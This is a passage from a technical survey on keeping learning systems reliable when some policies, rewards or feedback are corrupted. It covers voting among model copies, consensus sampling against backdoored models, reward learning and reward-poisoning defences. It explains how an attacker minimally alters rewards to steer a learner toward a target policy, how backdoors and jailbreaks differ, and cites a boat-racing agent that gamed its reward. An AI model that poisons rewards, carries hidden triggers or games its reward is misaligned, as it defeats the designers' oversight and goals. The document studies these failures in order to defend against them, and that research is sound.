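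An outside observer who knows that corruption is capped at 1 per cent couldn't tell either, since any of the 100 answers could be the adversary's. Counting votes may make things worse. If the adversary doubles the bad answer's probability to 2 per cent, each good answer has only about 0.99 per cent, and with enough copies the bad answer will almost always be the most popular.

One remedy is to group equivalent answers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) converts answers to a standard form before counting them, so that different wordings of the same acceptable answer are counted together. If all 99 good answers had the same standard form, that form would get 99 per cent of the votes on average, and a majority of three would fail 0.03 per cent of the time. However, grouping can't combine good answers that differ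 in substance, as two good plans for a bridge may. Benign copies then have to compare the plans on their merits and agree on one, which is the purpose of the discussion and approval vote.

### Plans that need a shared state

Agreement is harder to maintain over a sequence of decisions. Suppose that three copies try to prove a theorem, each with a different proof in mind, and vote on the first line. The winning line may make sense only to the copy that proposed it. In that case, the other two can't continue the proof or judge the next line, so that copy effectively controls the rest of the proof. If an adversary's first line looks as good as the others, it wins one time in three, and the failure rate for the whole proof is back to ε.

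Christiano therefore asks for more than agreement on actions. If a copy would use some private state to guide its later decisions, such as a plan or a half-finished argument, the group must be able to build a consensus version that serves the same purpose. The other copies can then continue from that version if one fails. It would also be enough if any two copies could share such a state, provided the third could arbitrate when they disagreed.

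A deterministic benign policy without memory, like the delivery cart's, avoids this problem because the current state alone determines its action. Three cart controllers could vote at every step, and the benign action would win throughout the episode unless at least two controllers were adversarial. With ε at 1 per cent, at least two are adversarial in 0.03 per cent of episodes, whatever their length.

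### The price in capability

The copies spend time arguing about proposals that they could have spent thinking about the decision. Christiano asks whether the gain in reliability is worth it. Let one round of capability amplification add Δ′ to the system's capability and multiply its failure rate by R′, and let one round of reliability amplification subtract Δ and divide the failure rate by R. Alternating the two can improve both qualities if

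Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

In the ten-copy task, R′ is about 10. A vote with q at 0.1 has an R of about 3, so the designer needs about two votes to reverse the tenfold increase in ε from each round of capability amplification, and these votes must reduce capability by less than the round adds. If voting instead reduces ε to about 3ε², a single vote more than reverses the increase when ε is below about 1 in 300 before the round. Christiano considered it quite plausible, but not certain, that some procedure would meet the condition.

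### Agreement without judging the answers

All of this assumes that benign copies can recognise a bad proposal better than chance. That may be impossible if the harm is well hidden, for instance in a program with a planted security flaw. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm that doesn't judge answers at all. It uses only the probabilities that k different models assign to them. The designer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, here the maximum number of rounds. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

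1. It draws an answer from a model picked at random.
2. It asks every model how probable that answer is.
3. It averages the s lowest of these probabilities, divides by the average of all k, and accepts the answer with the resulting probability.

If no answer passes within R rounds, the algorithm abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even though the algorithm has no information about which models those are.

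In an example with three models and s = 2, two models choose evenly among the 99 good answers and the third always gives the bad one. The two lowest probabilities for the bad answer are zero, so the algorithm never accepts it. Each round produces a good answer half the time, so the chance of abstaining after ten rounds is about 0.1 per cent. If the models were independent draws from Christiano's distribution, and benign ones gave bad answers zero probability, the failure rate would be at most 3ε² − 2ε³.

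The algorithm needs the safe models to overlap. If each model always gives the same good answer, but a different one from the others, no answer has a positive probability under two models, and the algorithm always abstains. Overlap between real language models can be very small, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation. They tested the method on artificial distributions and on image generation.

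They also expect it to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, and one prompt often works on many models. The protection against backdoors would disappear if the k models were copies of one trained model, since they would all contain the same trigger.

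*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method for groups with more safe models than unsafe ones. Its algorithm tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts, tries to identify models that are unsafe for a given task, and excludes them from the group's decision. This partly returns to identifying which policies are benign, though only for the task at hand.

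## Theorems on recovering the goal: corrupted rewards and imperfect advisers

An observer could try to infer the benign policy's goal and then compute a policy that serves it, rather than recover the benign policy itself. A goal applies to situations that a record of behaviour doesn't cover. For example, an observer who knows that the cart's job is to reach the dock can work out what the cart should do in a storeroom that the benign policy never enters, or in a different building. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. But this adds an ambiguity, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal.

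### One policy, many rewards

Suppose that the observer has removed all the corruption and knows that the benign policy is to go forward everywhere. The cart now runs indefinitely, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of 0.9. "Always forward" is optimal under any of these rewards:

- 1 for moving from the ramp into the dock, as before
- 1 for choosing "forward" anywhere, including in the dock
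- 0.9 for moving from the hall to the ramp and nothing for reaching the dock, with a penalty of 0.1 for waiting on the ramp and 1 for going back from it
- 0 for everything, in which case every policy is optimal

Potential shaping turns the first reward into the third. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ is 1 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

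Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out the full set of rewards that fit. A reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as the true one exactly when one can assign each state a number Ψ(s) such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γ · Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for the optimal actions and no others. (The zero reward drops out, because they assume that the benign policy takes every optimal action with positive probability.) If nothing the cart does in the dock earns anything, there are six rewards to find, for three actions in two places. The observer can choose Ψ freely for the hall and the ramp. That determines the two rewards for going forward, and the other four can take any value below a ceiling. So the behaviour puts limits on the six rewards but doesn't fix any of them.

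This ambiguity does no harm while the cart stays in the same building, because every reward in the set has the same optimal actions. But recovering the goal gains nothing there either. The reason to recover the goal was to handle new situations, where the ambiguity does matter. If the dock in another building is behind the hall, the cart should go back under the first reward in the list and forward under the second.

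Even a small change in the environment can leave an action's expected reward undetermined. Suppose that the new ramp is wet, and that a cart going forward on it slides back into the hall one time in ten. The observer has never seen this happen, so the reward for sliding back could be anything. If it is −59, the expected reward for going forward on the ramp is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−59) = −5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose effects have changed, some reward function produces them and still fits everything the observer saw in the old environment. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state.

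A benign policy that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than a perfect one. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · A), where A is the action's advantage (zero for the best action and negative for worse ones) and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. An observer who knows β can then calculate how much worse each mistake is. For example, if β = 1, a cart that goes forward, waits and goes back with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 seems to value going forward 1.25 more than waiting and 1.95 more than going back. But if an adversary inserted the waits and backward moves, these figures would not measure the designers' preferences.

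### When the reward signal itself is corrupt

A learner that can observe a reward signal might not need to infer the reward from behaviour, but that signal may also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game in which an agent scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The paper models such cases as a corrupt reward Markov decision process. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the learner sees. The learner's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the real environment. The corruption functions stay fixed, unlike in reward poisoning, where an attacker alters rewards during training.

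Their no-free-lunch theorem says that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

1. In the mirror image, the true reward in each state is 1 minus the original, and the corruption functions change so that the learner sees the same signals as before.
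2. The learner can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image.
3. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original. The highest possible total in the mirror image is t − m. The learner's regret is therefore M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image.
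4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. This holds in particular for the environment where M − m is largest.

For example, suppose a robot has 100 steps to divide between two rooms, one showing a reward of 1 per step and the other 0. If it stays in the first room and the signals are reversed, it earns 100 less than it could have. If it divides its time equally, it loses 50 whether the signals are right or reversed, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. The cart that went forward half the time and back half the time posed the same problem.

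Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since it allows the observed reward to be unrelated to the true one. They then assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that the learner can reach any state, stay in any state and find plenty of states with high true rewards. Under these assumptions, a learner can still do almost as badly as possible, even if it treats the signal only as evidence about the true reward. After exploring, it settles in the state that looks best. But the same signals could come from an environment where that state is really the worst, the state that looked worst is really the best, and no other state is corrupt. With 100 states at risk of corruption, the regret can approach 0.99 per step.

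### Feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner finds out about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state exaggerates its own reward, the learner never sees evidence to contradict it. Everitt and colleagues study decoupled feedback, in which a learner in one state can receive information about the reward of another. For example, a household robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Whether the information is corrupted then depends on the state the learner is in when it receives it.

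Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. If the learner receives the same report from both states, that the first has reward 0 and the second has reward 1, the report must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. A learner that observes each state's reward only while in that state sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second. It can rule out only true rewards of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so three possibilities remain.

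By the general theorem, the learner can find the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. Safe states serve the same purpose here as trusted demonstrations did for policies. Without them, the learner takes a majority vote, in which at most q votes can be wrong. The theorem also requires that the learner can get from any state to any other. The learning time is finite, but the bound on it is about 1.2 billion steps even for ten states, three actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states. The bound is this large because the proof uses a learner that moves at random.

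Everitt and colleagues think that stories about good and bad behaviour could meet the condition, since a learner can hear a story about one state in many others. They think careful human evaluations could also meet it, if done in a laboratory that the designers have made safe. Watching a human act is less promising, because a person's actions mostly give information about states a few steps away. In one of their examples, a learner misperceives a person's actions in one state, concludes that the person likes being there, and stays permanently.

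The vote works for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the learner is. It doesn't help if the people giving the feedback share a mistaken belief, because they then make the same error whatever state the learner is in.

Where such cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the learner choose at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. This method, called quantilisation, makes the learner less likely to end up in one of a few corrupt states, though it doesn't identify the true reward. Under the assumptions that made the other learners fail, a quantilising learner's regret is at most about 0.06 per step if at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt. In a 25-tile grid with four good tiles and one corrupt one, a standard learner earned an average true reward of 0.009, compared with 0.765 for the best of three quantilising agents.

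### Corruption that stands out

A learner can also check a state's reward against those of its neighbours. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually from state to state, while corruption produces sudden jumps. The learner has a measure of the distance between any two states, and their true rewards never differ by more than that distance. If their observed rewards differ by more, the pair is called a violation, and at least one of the two states must be corrupt.

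To identify the corrupt states, Mancuso and colleagues need a further condition. Each corrupt state must have more violations with clean states than any clean state has with all states together. One can also add up the sizes of the violations instead of counting them. Their algorithm sorts the states by their violations and removes them one at a time, starting with the worst, until the next state has no violations with those that remain. Under their assumptions, it removes every corrupt state and no clean one.

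One of their test environments is a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 10 in the top left corner. True rewards fall gradually to 6 along the far edges, but two other corners are corrupt and show 11. With distance measured in moves, each corrupt corner has eight violations with clean cells. Each clean cell has at most two violations, because it can have them only with the corrupt corners. The algorithm therefore removes both corrupt corners and stops.

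The learner still needs a reward for the states it has removed. For each one, it subtracts the distance to each clean state from that clean state's reward and takes the highest result, which is the lowest value the clean states allow. For either corner, this gives 6, which happens to be the true value. Mancuso and colleagues prove that a learner using these values finds a truly optimal policy if at least one optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states. They call this assumption very strong, especially when chance affects where the agent moves.

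In the experiments, a standard learner went to a corrupt corner and got a true return of 48. With the detection method it got 64, the same as a learner that saw the true rewards, though it needed almost twice as many episodes. It also got 64 in a second grid, where the best route passed through corrupt cells and the theorem no longer applied.

The method depends heavily on the distance measure, which the learner must have beforehand. In many real goals, the reward changes abruptly from one state to the next. The original cart earns 1 for reaching the dock and nothing on the ramp, so the distance between the two must be at least 1, or the method will treat the real reward as a possible fault. Choosing a suitable distance therefore requires knowing a good deal about the goal. An adversary who knows the distance can also raise rewards gradually over a whole region, so that no two states' rewards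 differ by more than the distance between them.

### Telling goals from errors

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees the agent's behaviour but no reward signal. Even when the observer can assume that the behaviour is optimal, the reward is ambiguous, though watching the agent in many different environments reduces this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe another kind of ambiguity, which arises when the agent makes errors of an unknown sort and which no amount of observation removes.

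They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner includes the agent's skills as well as its biases. An explanation of a policy is a planner and a reward that together produce it. Without any limit on planners, every reward function explains every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and does what the agent did. These explanations all fit a cart that always goes forward:

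| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| The cart wants to reach the dock | It plans well |
| The cart wants to stay away from the dock | It always does the opposite of what good planning recommends |
| The cart wants nothing | It goes forward whatever the reward |
| The cart wants to choose "forward" | It takes whichever action earns most immediately |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last three, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two rows of the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest explanations. The second row is the true explanation with two signs reversed,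 so it is about as long as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann prove both claims for programming languages in which these small operations take little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it would have to specify how strong each human bias is, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about which behaviour is rational, so these judgements contain information that the behaviour alone doesn't. Even if the conjecture were false, the reversed explanation would remain, and acting on a reversed goal is about the worst thing a learner could do.

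However, their result about the reversed explanation is weaker than it may seem. The proof shows only that the true and reversed explanations differ in length by at most a constant. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's weight, so if the reversed version were ten bits longer, the prior would favour the true one by about 1,000 to 1. Which is shorter may depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with what the agent wants.

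One objection to the argument is that it seems to apply to physics too. Physicists divide what happens in the world into laws and initial conditions, and this division also has degenerate versions, such as a "law" that lists every event. If simplicity can't separate goals from errors, perhaps it can't separate laws from initial conditions either, yet physicists seem to manage it. The counter-reply is that the simplest way to predict human behaviour may not involve planners and rewards. The universe plausibly has laws, but people probably don't have a reward function in their heads, and if they don't, there is no true division between goals and errors that a preference for simplicity could recover.

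Another suggestion is to measure simplicity differently, for example by including running time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly cleverer planner makes the degenerate explanations fast too. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the third row, which has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the fourth.

Looking inside the agent may help more. In an example from their appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must decide whether to call or fold. She would call whether she wanted to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, but her algorithm could show which she wants. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob to win. But this works only if the observer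 can tell what the parts of her algorithm represent, which is much harder with a brain than with labelled code.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that the benign policy is optimal and corruption is capped. It limits the planner to taking an optimal action with probability at least 1 − α, which is why forward had to be an optimal action in the earlier ramp example. Reversing the reward would make forward the worst action, so the reversed explanation no longer fits unless all three actions are equally good. The zero reward still fits, as do the other rewards with the same optimal actions. The assumption would be wrong for a person with a systematic bias, who may make the same mistake whenever a certain situation comes up.

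### An adviser whom the learner can trust in some states

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, instead lets the learner ask for help. In delegative reinforcement learning, the learner sees the reward signal, and at each step it either acts or lets an adviser act for it. Her earlier proposal, delegative inverse reinforcement learning, required the adviser to choose the optimal action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) replaces this requirement with a much weaker one.

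The condition separates small losses from catastrophes. Suppose a cart earns 1 for every step it spends in the dock, and its discounted total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a cart that goes straight to the dock earns 0.98. If it waits once on the way, it earns 0.97, and if it drives off the edge of the ramp, it earns 0. As γ approaches 1, giving future rewards more weight, the loss from waiting approaches zero but the loss from the fall does not. A sane adviser never takes an action whose loss persists in this limit, and it takes a nearly optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε. With ε at 0.04, an adviser that waits 95 per cent of the time and goes forward 5 per cent of the time is sane, although a learner that copied its most common action would never move.

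Kosoy then allows for corrupt states, where both the adviser and the reward signal may be unreliable. The adviser is "locally sane" if the learner starts in an uncorrupt state and four conditions hold in every uncorrupt state:

- The adviser never takes an action that could lead to a corrupt state.
- It never takes a catastrophic action.
- It takes a nearly optimal action with probability above ε.
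- At least one nearly optimal action is certain to keep the learner in uncorrupt states.

The learner is given a finite list of possible environments and how the adviser would behave in each. From time to time it picks an environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and tries to act well in it. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might have taken the same action in every environment still on the list. A sane adviser never does anything catastrophic, so such an action is safe whichever environment is real. If no action meets this condition, the learner lets the adviser act and updates its beliefs from what the adviser does. It also drops environments that have become very improbable.

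Kosoy proves that the learner's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). If the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows 16-fold, the bound on the loss halves. The number of delegations grows only with the fourth root of the horizon, so the learner needs the adviser for a shrinking share of the time. The learner has a single run and cannot start again after a mistake.

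To handle corruption, the proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single dead-end state that gives no reward. The learner therefore never finds out what a benign policy would do in a corrupt state, but it doesn't need to, because the fourth condition ensures that it can do well without entering one. Kosoy calls the assumptions unrealistic for human advisers. They require the adviser to be able to avoid every catastrophe already, which makes the theory unsuitable for the use that interests her most, an AI system that helps to prevent catastrophes.

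Michael Cohen raised another objection in a comment on the post. The proof sets aside any states that the learner can't reach from its starting point, and he pointed out that this might leave only one. He concluded that the result seems to apply only to ergodic environments, where the agent can get from any state to any other. That doesn't follow, because an agent may be able to reach a state but not return from it. The cart can reach every place from the hall but can never leave the dock, so its environment isn't ergodic, yet the proof sets aside none of its states. Cohen is right that the guarantee covers only the states the learner can reach from its starting point, so it means little when there are very few of them.

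He also questioned Kosoy's remark that standard regret bounds apply only when learning takes place in episodes. He seems right, since Everitt and colleagues rely on UCRL2, an algorithm whose regret bound doesn't require episodes. The bound does require that the learner can get from any state to any other, a requirement Kosoy avoids by using an adviser.

### What rules out the mirror image

The no-free-lunch theorem and the reversed explanation both describe a world that looks the same to the learner but has the opposite goal. Each positive result needs an assumption that excludes this world.

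| Approach | What excludes the opposite goal | What the learner must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | The learner can observe each state's reward from a safe state or from more than 2q states | Which states are safe, or the limit q |
| Spiky corruption | Corrupt states have more violations than clean ones | The distance between any two states |
| Capped corruption of an optimal policy | An optimal action has probability at least 1 − α in every state | The cap α |
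| Delegative reinforcement learning | The possible environments agree on the reward wherever both count the current state as uncorrupt | The list of environments, and how the adviser behaves in each |

For spiky corruption, assuming that the true reward changes gradually isn't enough to recover it, since its mirror image changes just as gradually. The condition on violations rules out the mirror image, under which almost every state would be corrupt but few or none would stand out.

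The learner can discover some false assumptions from its data. For instance, if more than q states contradict every possible value of some reward, the limit q is too low. Local sanity is harder to check safely, because the first clear evidence against it may be an adviser's catastrophic action, which the learner can't undo.

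## Robust reinforcement learning theory: guarantees without identifying the benign policy

Robust reinforcement learning aims to find a policy that does well whichever candidate is the benign policy, which may be possible even when an observer can't tell which one it is. The field's theorems guarantee a return, most of them without identifying the benign policy or the adversary. These guarantees require the learner to know or observe more about the reward than an imitator usually does.

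### Choosing for the worst case

Each candidate in the consistent set implies something about what the designers want, so each comes with its own reward. Let J_i(π) be the average return of a policy π if candidate i is the real one. Worst-case choice picks the policy whose lowest return across the candidates is as high as possible:

max over π of min over i of J_i(π).

Suppose the cart goes forward from the ramp half the time and back half the time, the cap is 0.5, and the observer knows that the benign policy is deterministic. A customer is waiting at the dock if the designers want the cart to go forward, and in the hall if they want it to go back. Delivering a parcel to the right place earns 10, and to the wrong place 0. If the cart waits, the customer comes to the ramp to fetch the parcel, which earns 7.

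| Policy | Return if the customer is at the dock | Return if the customer is in the hall | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always back | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Forward or back, by coin toss | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always wait | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Waiting is the safest policy, although it matches neither candidate. The observer can be sure that the benign policy never waits, because the observed cart never does. If fetching the parcel earned less than 5, tossing a coin would be safest, and that also matches neither candidate. The observer needs to know the returns in the table, but not which of the two columns applies.

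### Rewards that an attacker has changed

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) uses worst-case optimisation to protect a learner whose rewards an attacker has changed. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy, so it changes the rewards just enough to make that policy beat every other deterministic policy by a fixed margin. The learner sees only the poisoned rewards, but it can find the target policy by optimising them, and it can work out which true rewards would have led such an attacker to produce them.

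In their simplest example there is one state, and the attack changes the rewards of only three actions. The true rewards are 10, 9 and 3, the target is the action worth 3, and the margin is 1. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, its cheapest option is to raise the target's reward to 8 and lower the other two to 7. The learner sees 7, 7 and 8, and reasons as follows:

1. The cheapest attack adds to the target exactly what it takes from the two rivals. The true rewards must therefore be 7 + x, 7 + y and 8 − x − y, where x and y are at least 0.
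2. Nothing limits x and y from above, so the target may be a terrible action. If a policy takes the target more often than one of the rivals, some values of x and y make its return as low as one likes.
3. A policy that takes all three actions equally often earns 22/3, or about 7.33, whatever x and y are. Taking the target less often would lower the guaranteed return, because the target has the highest poisoned reward.

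The best action earns 10 and the target earns 3, so the safest policy is again neither the best policy nor the target. The same happens in a chain of four states, where the optimal policy scores 0.34 under the true rewards, the defence 0.03 and the target −0.42. For attacks that minimise squared changes, Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defence's true score is at least its score under the poisoned rewards. The learner can therefore calculate this guarantee without knowing the true rewards, and can find the defence policy efficiently by linear programming.

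All this depends on the attacker changing the rewards as little as possible. If the attacker doesn't care how much it changes, any true reward is possible and no policy has a guarantee. If it minimises only the largest single change, the guarantee fails in some environments. The learner must also assume an upper limit on the margin. If that limit is too low, the learner treats the poisoned rewards as the true ones and adopts the target policy. In experiments, random noise in the rewards also weakened the defence, because it hid some of the ties that reveal which actions the attacker has changed. An attacker willing to change the rewards slightly more than necessary could presumably hide these ties on purpose.

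Some environments need no such defence, because an attacker would have to alter the rewards too much to steer a learner towards the target policy. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies environments where rewards and transitions are linear functions of a list of features, and learners whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. An attack on such a learner can succeed with little change to the rewards, because the attacker needs to alter them only when the learner departs from the target policy, which happens less and less often once the target looks best.

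Their theorem gives the condition for this to work. The attacker must be able to find rewards of the same linear form that leave the rewards for the target's own actions unchanged and make those actions strictly the best in every state the target visits. A convex optimisation program can check this condition. For example, suppose a cart's reward is proportional to its speed, and the attacker wants it to crawl. The attacker can't change the reward per unit of speed without changing the reward for crawling, so full speed stays the best choice and an attack using little corruption fails. If each speed had its own feature, the attacker could lower the reward for full speed alone.

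The proof that an environment is robust requires only that one standard learner resist small attacks, so other learners might still be vulnerable. The result applies to the linear model of an environment, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that there may be no guarantee for the original environment if the model only approximates it.

### What corruption during training costs

Other theorems limit how much the attacker can corrupt, without assuming that it has a target or tries to save effort. The attacker can change both the rewards and the transitions. These theorems bound the return the learner loses while it is learning. Regret is again the learner's shortfall from the best policy, here added up over T episodes in the uncorrupted environment.

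*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* gave the first bound of this kind in 2019. Its worst-case regret bound is (1 + C)√T + C², where C is the number of corrupted episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for the size of the environment. An adversary can do lasting damage by corrupting the earliest episodes, when ordinary learners do most of their exploring. The paper's algorithm therefore runs several learners in parallel, each more tolerant of corruption than the last, and uses the more tolerant ones to correct the others. A simpler method, which eliminates bad actions and samples evenly from the rest, works well for one-step decisions, but its regret can grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

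*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) measured corruption by the size of the changes and lowered the bound to √T + C². *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reached √T + C, which matches a known lower bound. Its learner doesn't need to know C because it runs several algorithms that each assume a different amount of corruption and compares their performance.

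The table shows how these bounds grow for a million episodes, if an episode's return is between 0 and 1.

| Corruption C | Bound from 2019 | Chen and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 2,000 |
| 50,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 51,000 |

"No guarantee" means that the bound exceeds a million, the most any learner could lose. The table omits the bounds' constants, and the papers measure C slightly differently, so only the growth rates are comparable. The best rate is harder to achieve in large environments. For linear ones, the algorithm from Wei and colleagues that achieves √T + C is computationally inefficient, and their efficient one achieves only √((1 + C)T).

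If the adversary corrupts a fixed share ε of episodes, C grows in proportion to T, and the average regret per episode stays at order ε instead of shrinking to zero. Zhang and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order for a more powerful adversary, and a one-step example shows where it comes from. Suppose an agent can go left or right. In one environment, going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.505 and going right gives it with probability 0.495. In the other, these probabilities are reversed. The adversary removes the reward in 0.5% of the episodes where the agent takes the better action, and adds one in 0.5% of the episodes where it takes the worse action. Both actions then appear to give a reward exactly half the time in both environments, so no learner can guarantee a lower expected regret than a coin toss, which has an expected regret of 0.005 per episode.

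Zhang and colleagues also show how close existing methods come to this limit. Natural policy gradient, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps, has a loss of order √ε if the corrupted rewards stay within the normal range. A version that filters the data has a loss of order ε^(1/4), even when the adversary can insert rewards of any size. If ε is 0.01, and ignoring constants, the loss is 0.1 for the standard method and about 0.32 for the filtered one, compared with a lower limit of 0.01. Neither method requires knowing ε, but the learner must be able to start episodes from a wide enough range of states.

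### Moving before or after the learner

The adversary in Wei and colleagues' theorem commits to its corruption before each episode, whereas the one in Zhang and colleagues' theorem sees each step first. Chen and colleagues give a separate bound for each case. If the adversary corrupts only rewards and must commit before seeing which policy the learner has drawn, their bound is √T + C. If it can see the learner's actions first, the bound is √T + C². With C = 100 and a million episodes, the bounds are 1,100 and 11,000. These are upper bounds for two different algorithms, so the difference may partly reflect the algorithms rather than the adversary's advantage.

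In the repeated one-step decisions that Liu and colleagues study, matching upper and lower bounds show that the advantage of moving second is real. The added regret scales with d times the total corruption when the adversary moves second, and √d times when it moves first. They explain this difference as two ways of measuring the same attack, in which the adversary plans a change for every possible action beforehand. The total corruption includes only the change to the action the learner takes if the adversary moves second, but the largest planned change if it moves first.

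For example, suppose an adversary wants to change the reward of one action by 1, and the learner takes that action in 1 per cent of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the adversary uses about 10 units of its budget if it acts after seeing the learner's action, and 1,000 if it must act before. Randomising therefore makes an adversary that acts first waste most of its budget, but if the learner is deterministic, the adversary can predict the next action and waste nothing. Liu and colleagues' algorithm draws each action independently from a fixed distribution. Some earlier algorithms specified only how many times to take each action, so a learner could follow them on a predictable schedule and lose this advantage.

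In a model of corrupted human feedback, the adversary sees even more. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, have a person compare each episode with a fixed reference episode. The adversary sees the honest answer before it decides whether to flip it, and can flip at most C answers in K episodes. The learner tries to improve the average return of the worst share q of episodes. When it knows the transition rule, the main terms of the regret bound are

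(d/κ) · (√(K/q) + C/q),

where d is the number of reward features and κ measures how strongly a person's answers respond to differences in reward.

Corruption does more harm when the objective focuses on rare bad outcomes. If q is 0.05, the term for ordinary learning is about 4.5 times as large as for the plain average, but the term for corruption is 20 times as large, because an error that affects the worst episodes can count for up to 1/q times its usual weight. To limit the damage, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve features it has little data on. It sets each weight before the person answers, so the adversary can't influence the weight by flipping that answer. Unlike Wei and colleagues' learner, this algorithm must be given an upper limit on C.

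### When the adversary replaces the agent's actions

The action-robust Markov decision process of Tessler and colleagues applies the mixture formula to the learner's own policy, at a known rate η. The agent and the adversary contribute separate terms to the mixture, so the agent should take the best action available and the adversary will insert the worst. The value of a state is therefore

V(s) = (1 − η) · max_a Q(s, a) + η · min_a Q(s, a),

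where Q(s, a) is the return from executing a in state s and facing the adversary from then on. (This follows from the definitions, as do the figures in the next example.)

A cart in the hall can deliver by a steep ramp or a level corridor, and takes one more action on either route. On the ramp, the right action earns 10 and the worst sends the cart over the edge, for −20. In the corridor, the right action earns 8 and the worst earns 0. With no adversary, the ramp is better by 2. At a corruption rate of η = 0.1, the ramp is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and the corridor 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the corridor is the robust choice. The two routes are equally good when η is 1/11, about 9 per cent.

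A learner that trains while something is changing its actions may or may not discover this. Langlois and Everitt, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), study modified-action Markov decision processes, in which the executed action can depend in any way on the state and the agent's policy. The mixture formula is a special case, and so is a human supervisor who overrides dangerous actions. They find that the result depends on what the learning algorithm optimises:

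| What the algorithm optimises | Example | Response to modified actions | Route at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total reward it receives | Evolution strategies | Adapts to all of them | Corridor |
| Its estimates, assuming that it will execute the best next action | Q-learning | Ignores them | Ramp |
| Its estimates, using the next action its policy picks | One version of Sarsa | Ignores them | Ramp |
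| Its estimates, using the next action actually executed | Another version of Sarsa | Adapts to later ones, ignores the current one | Corridor |

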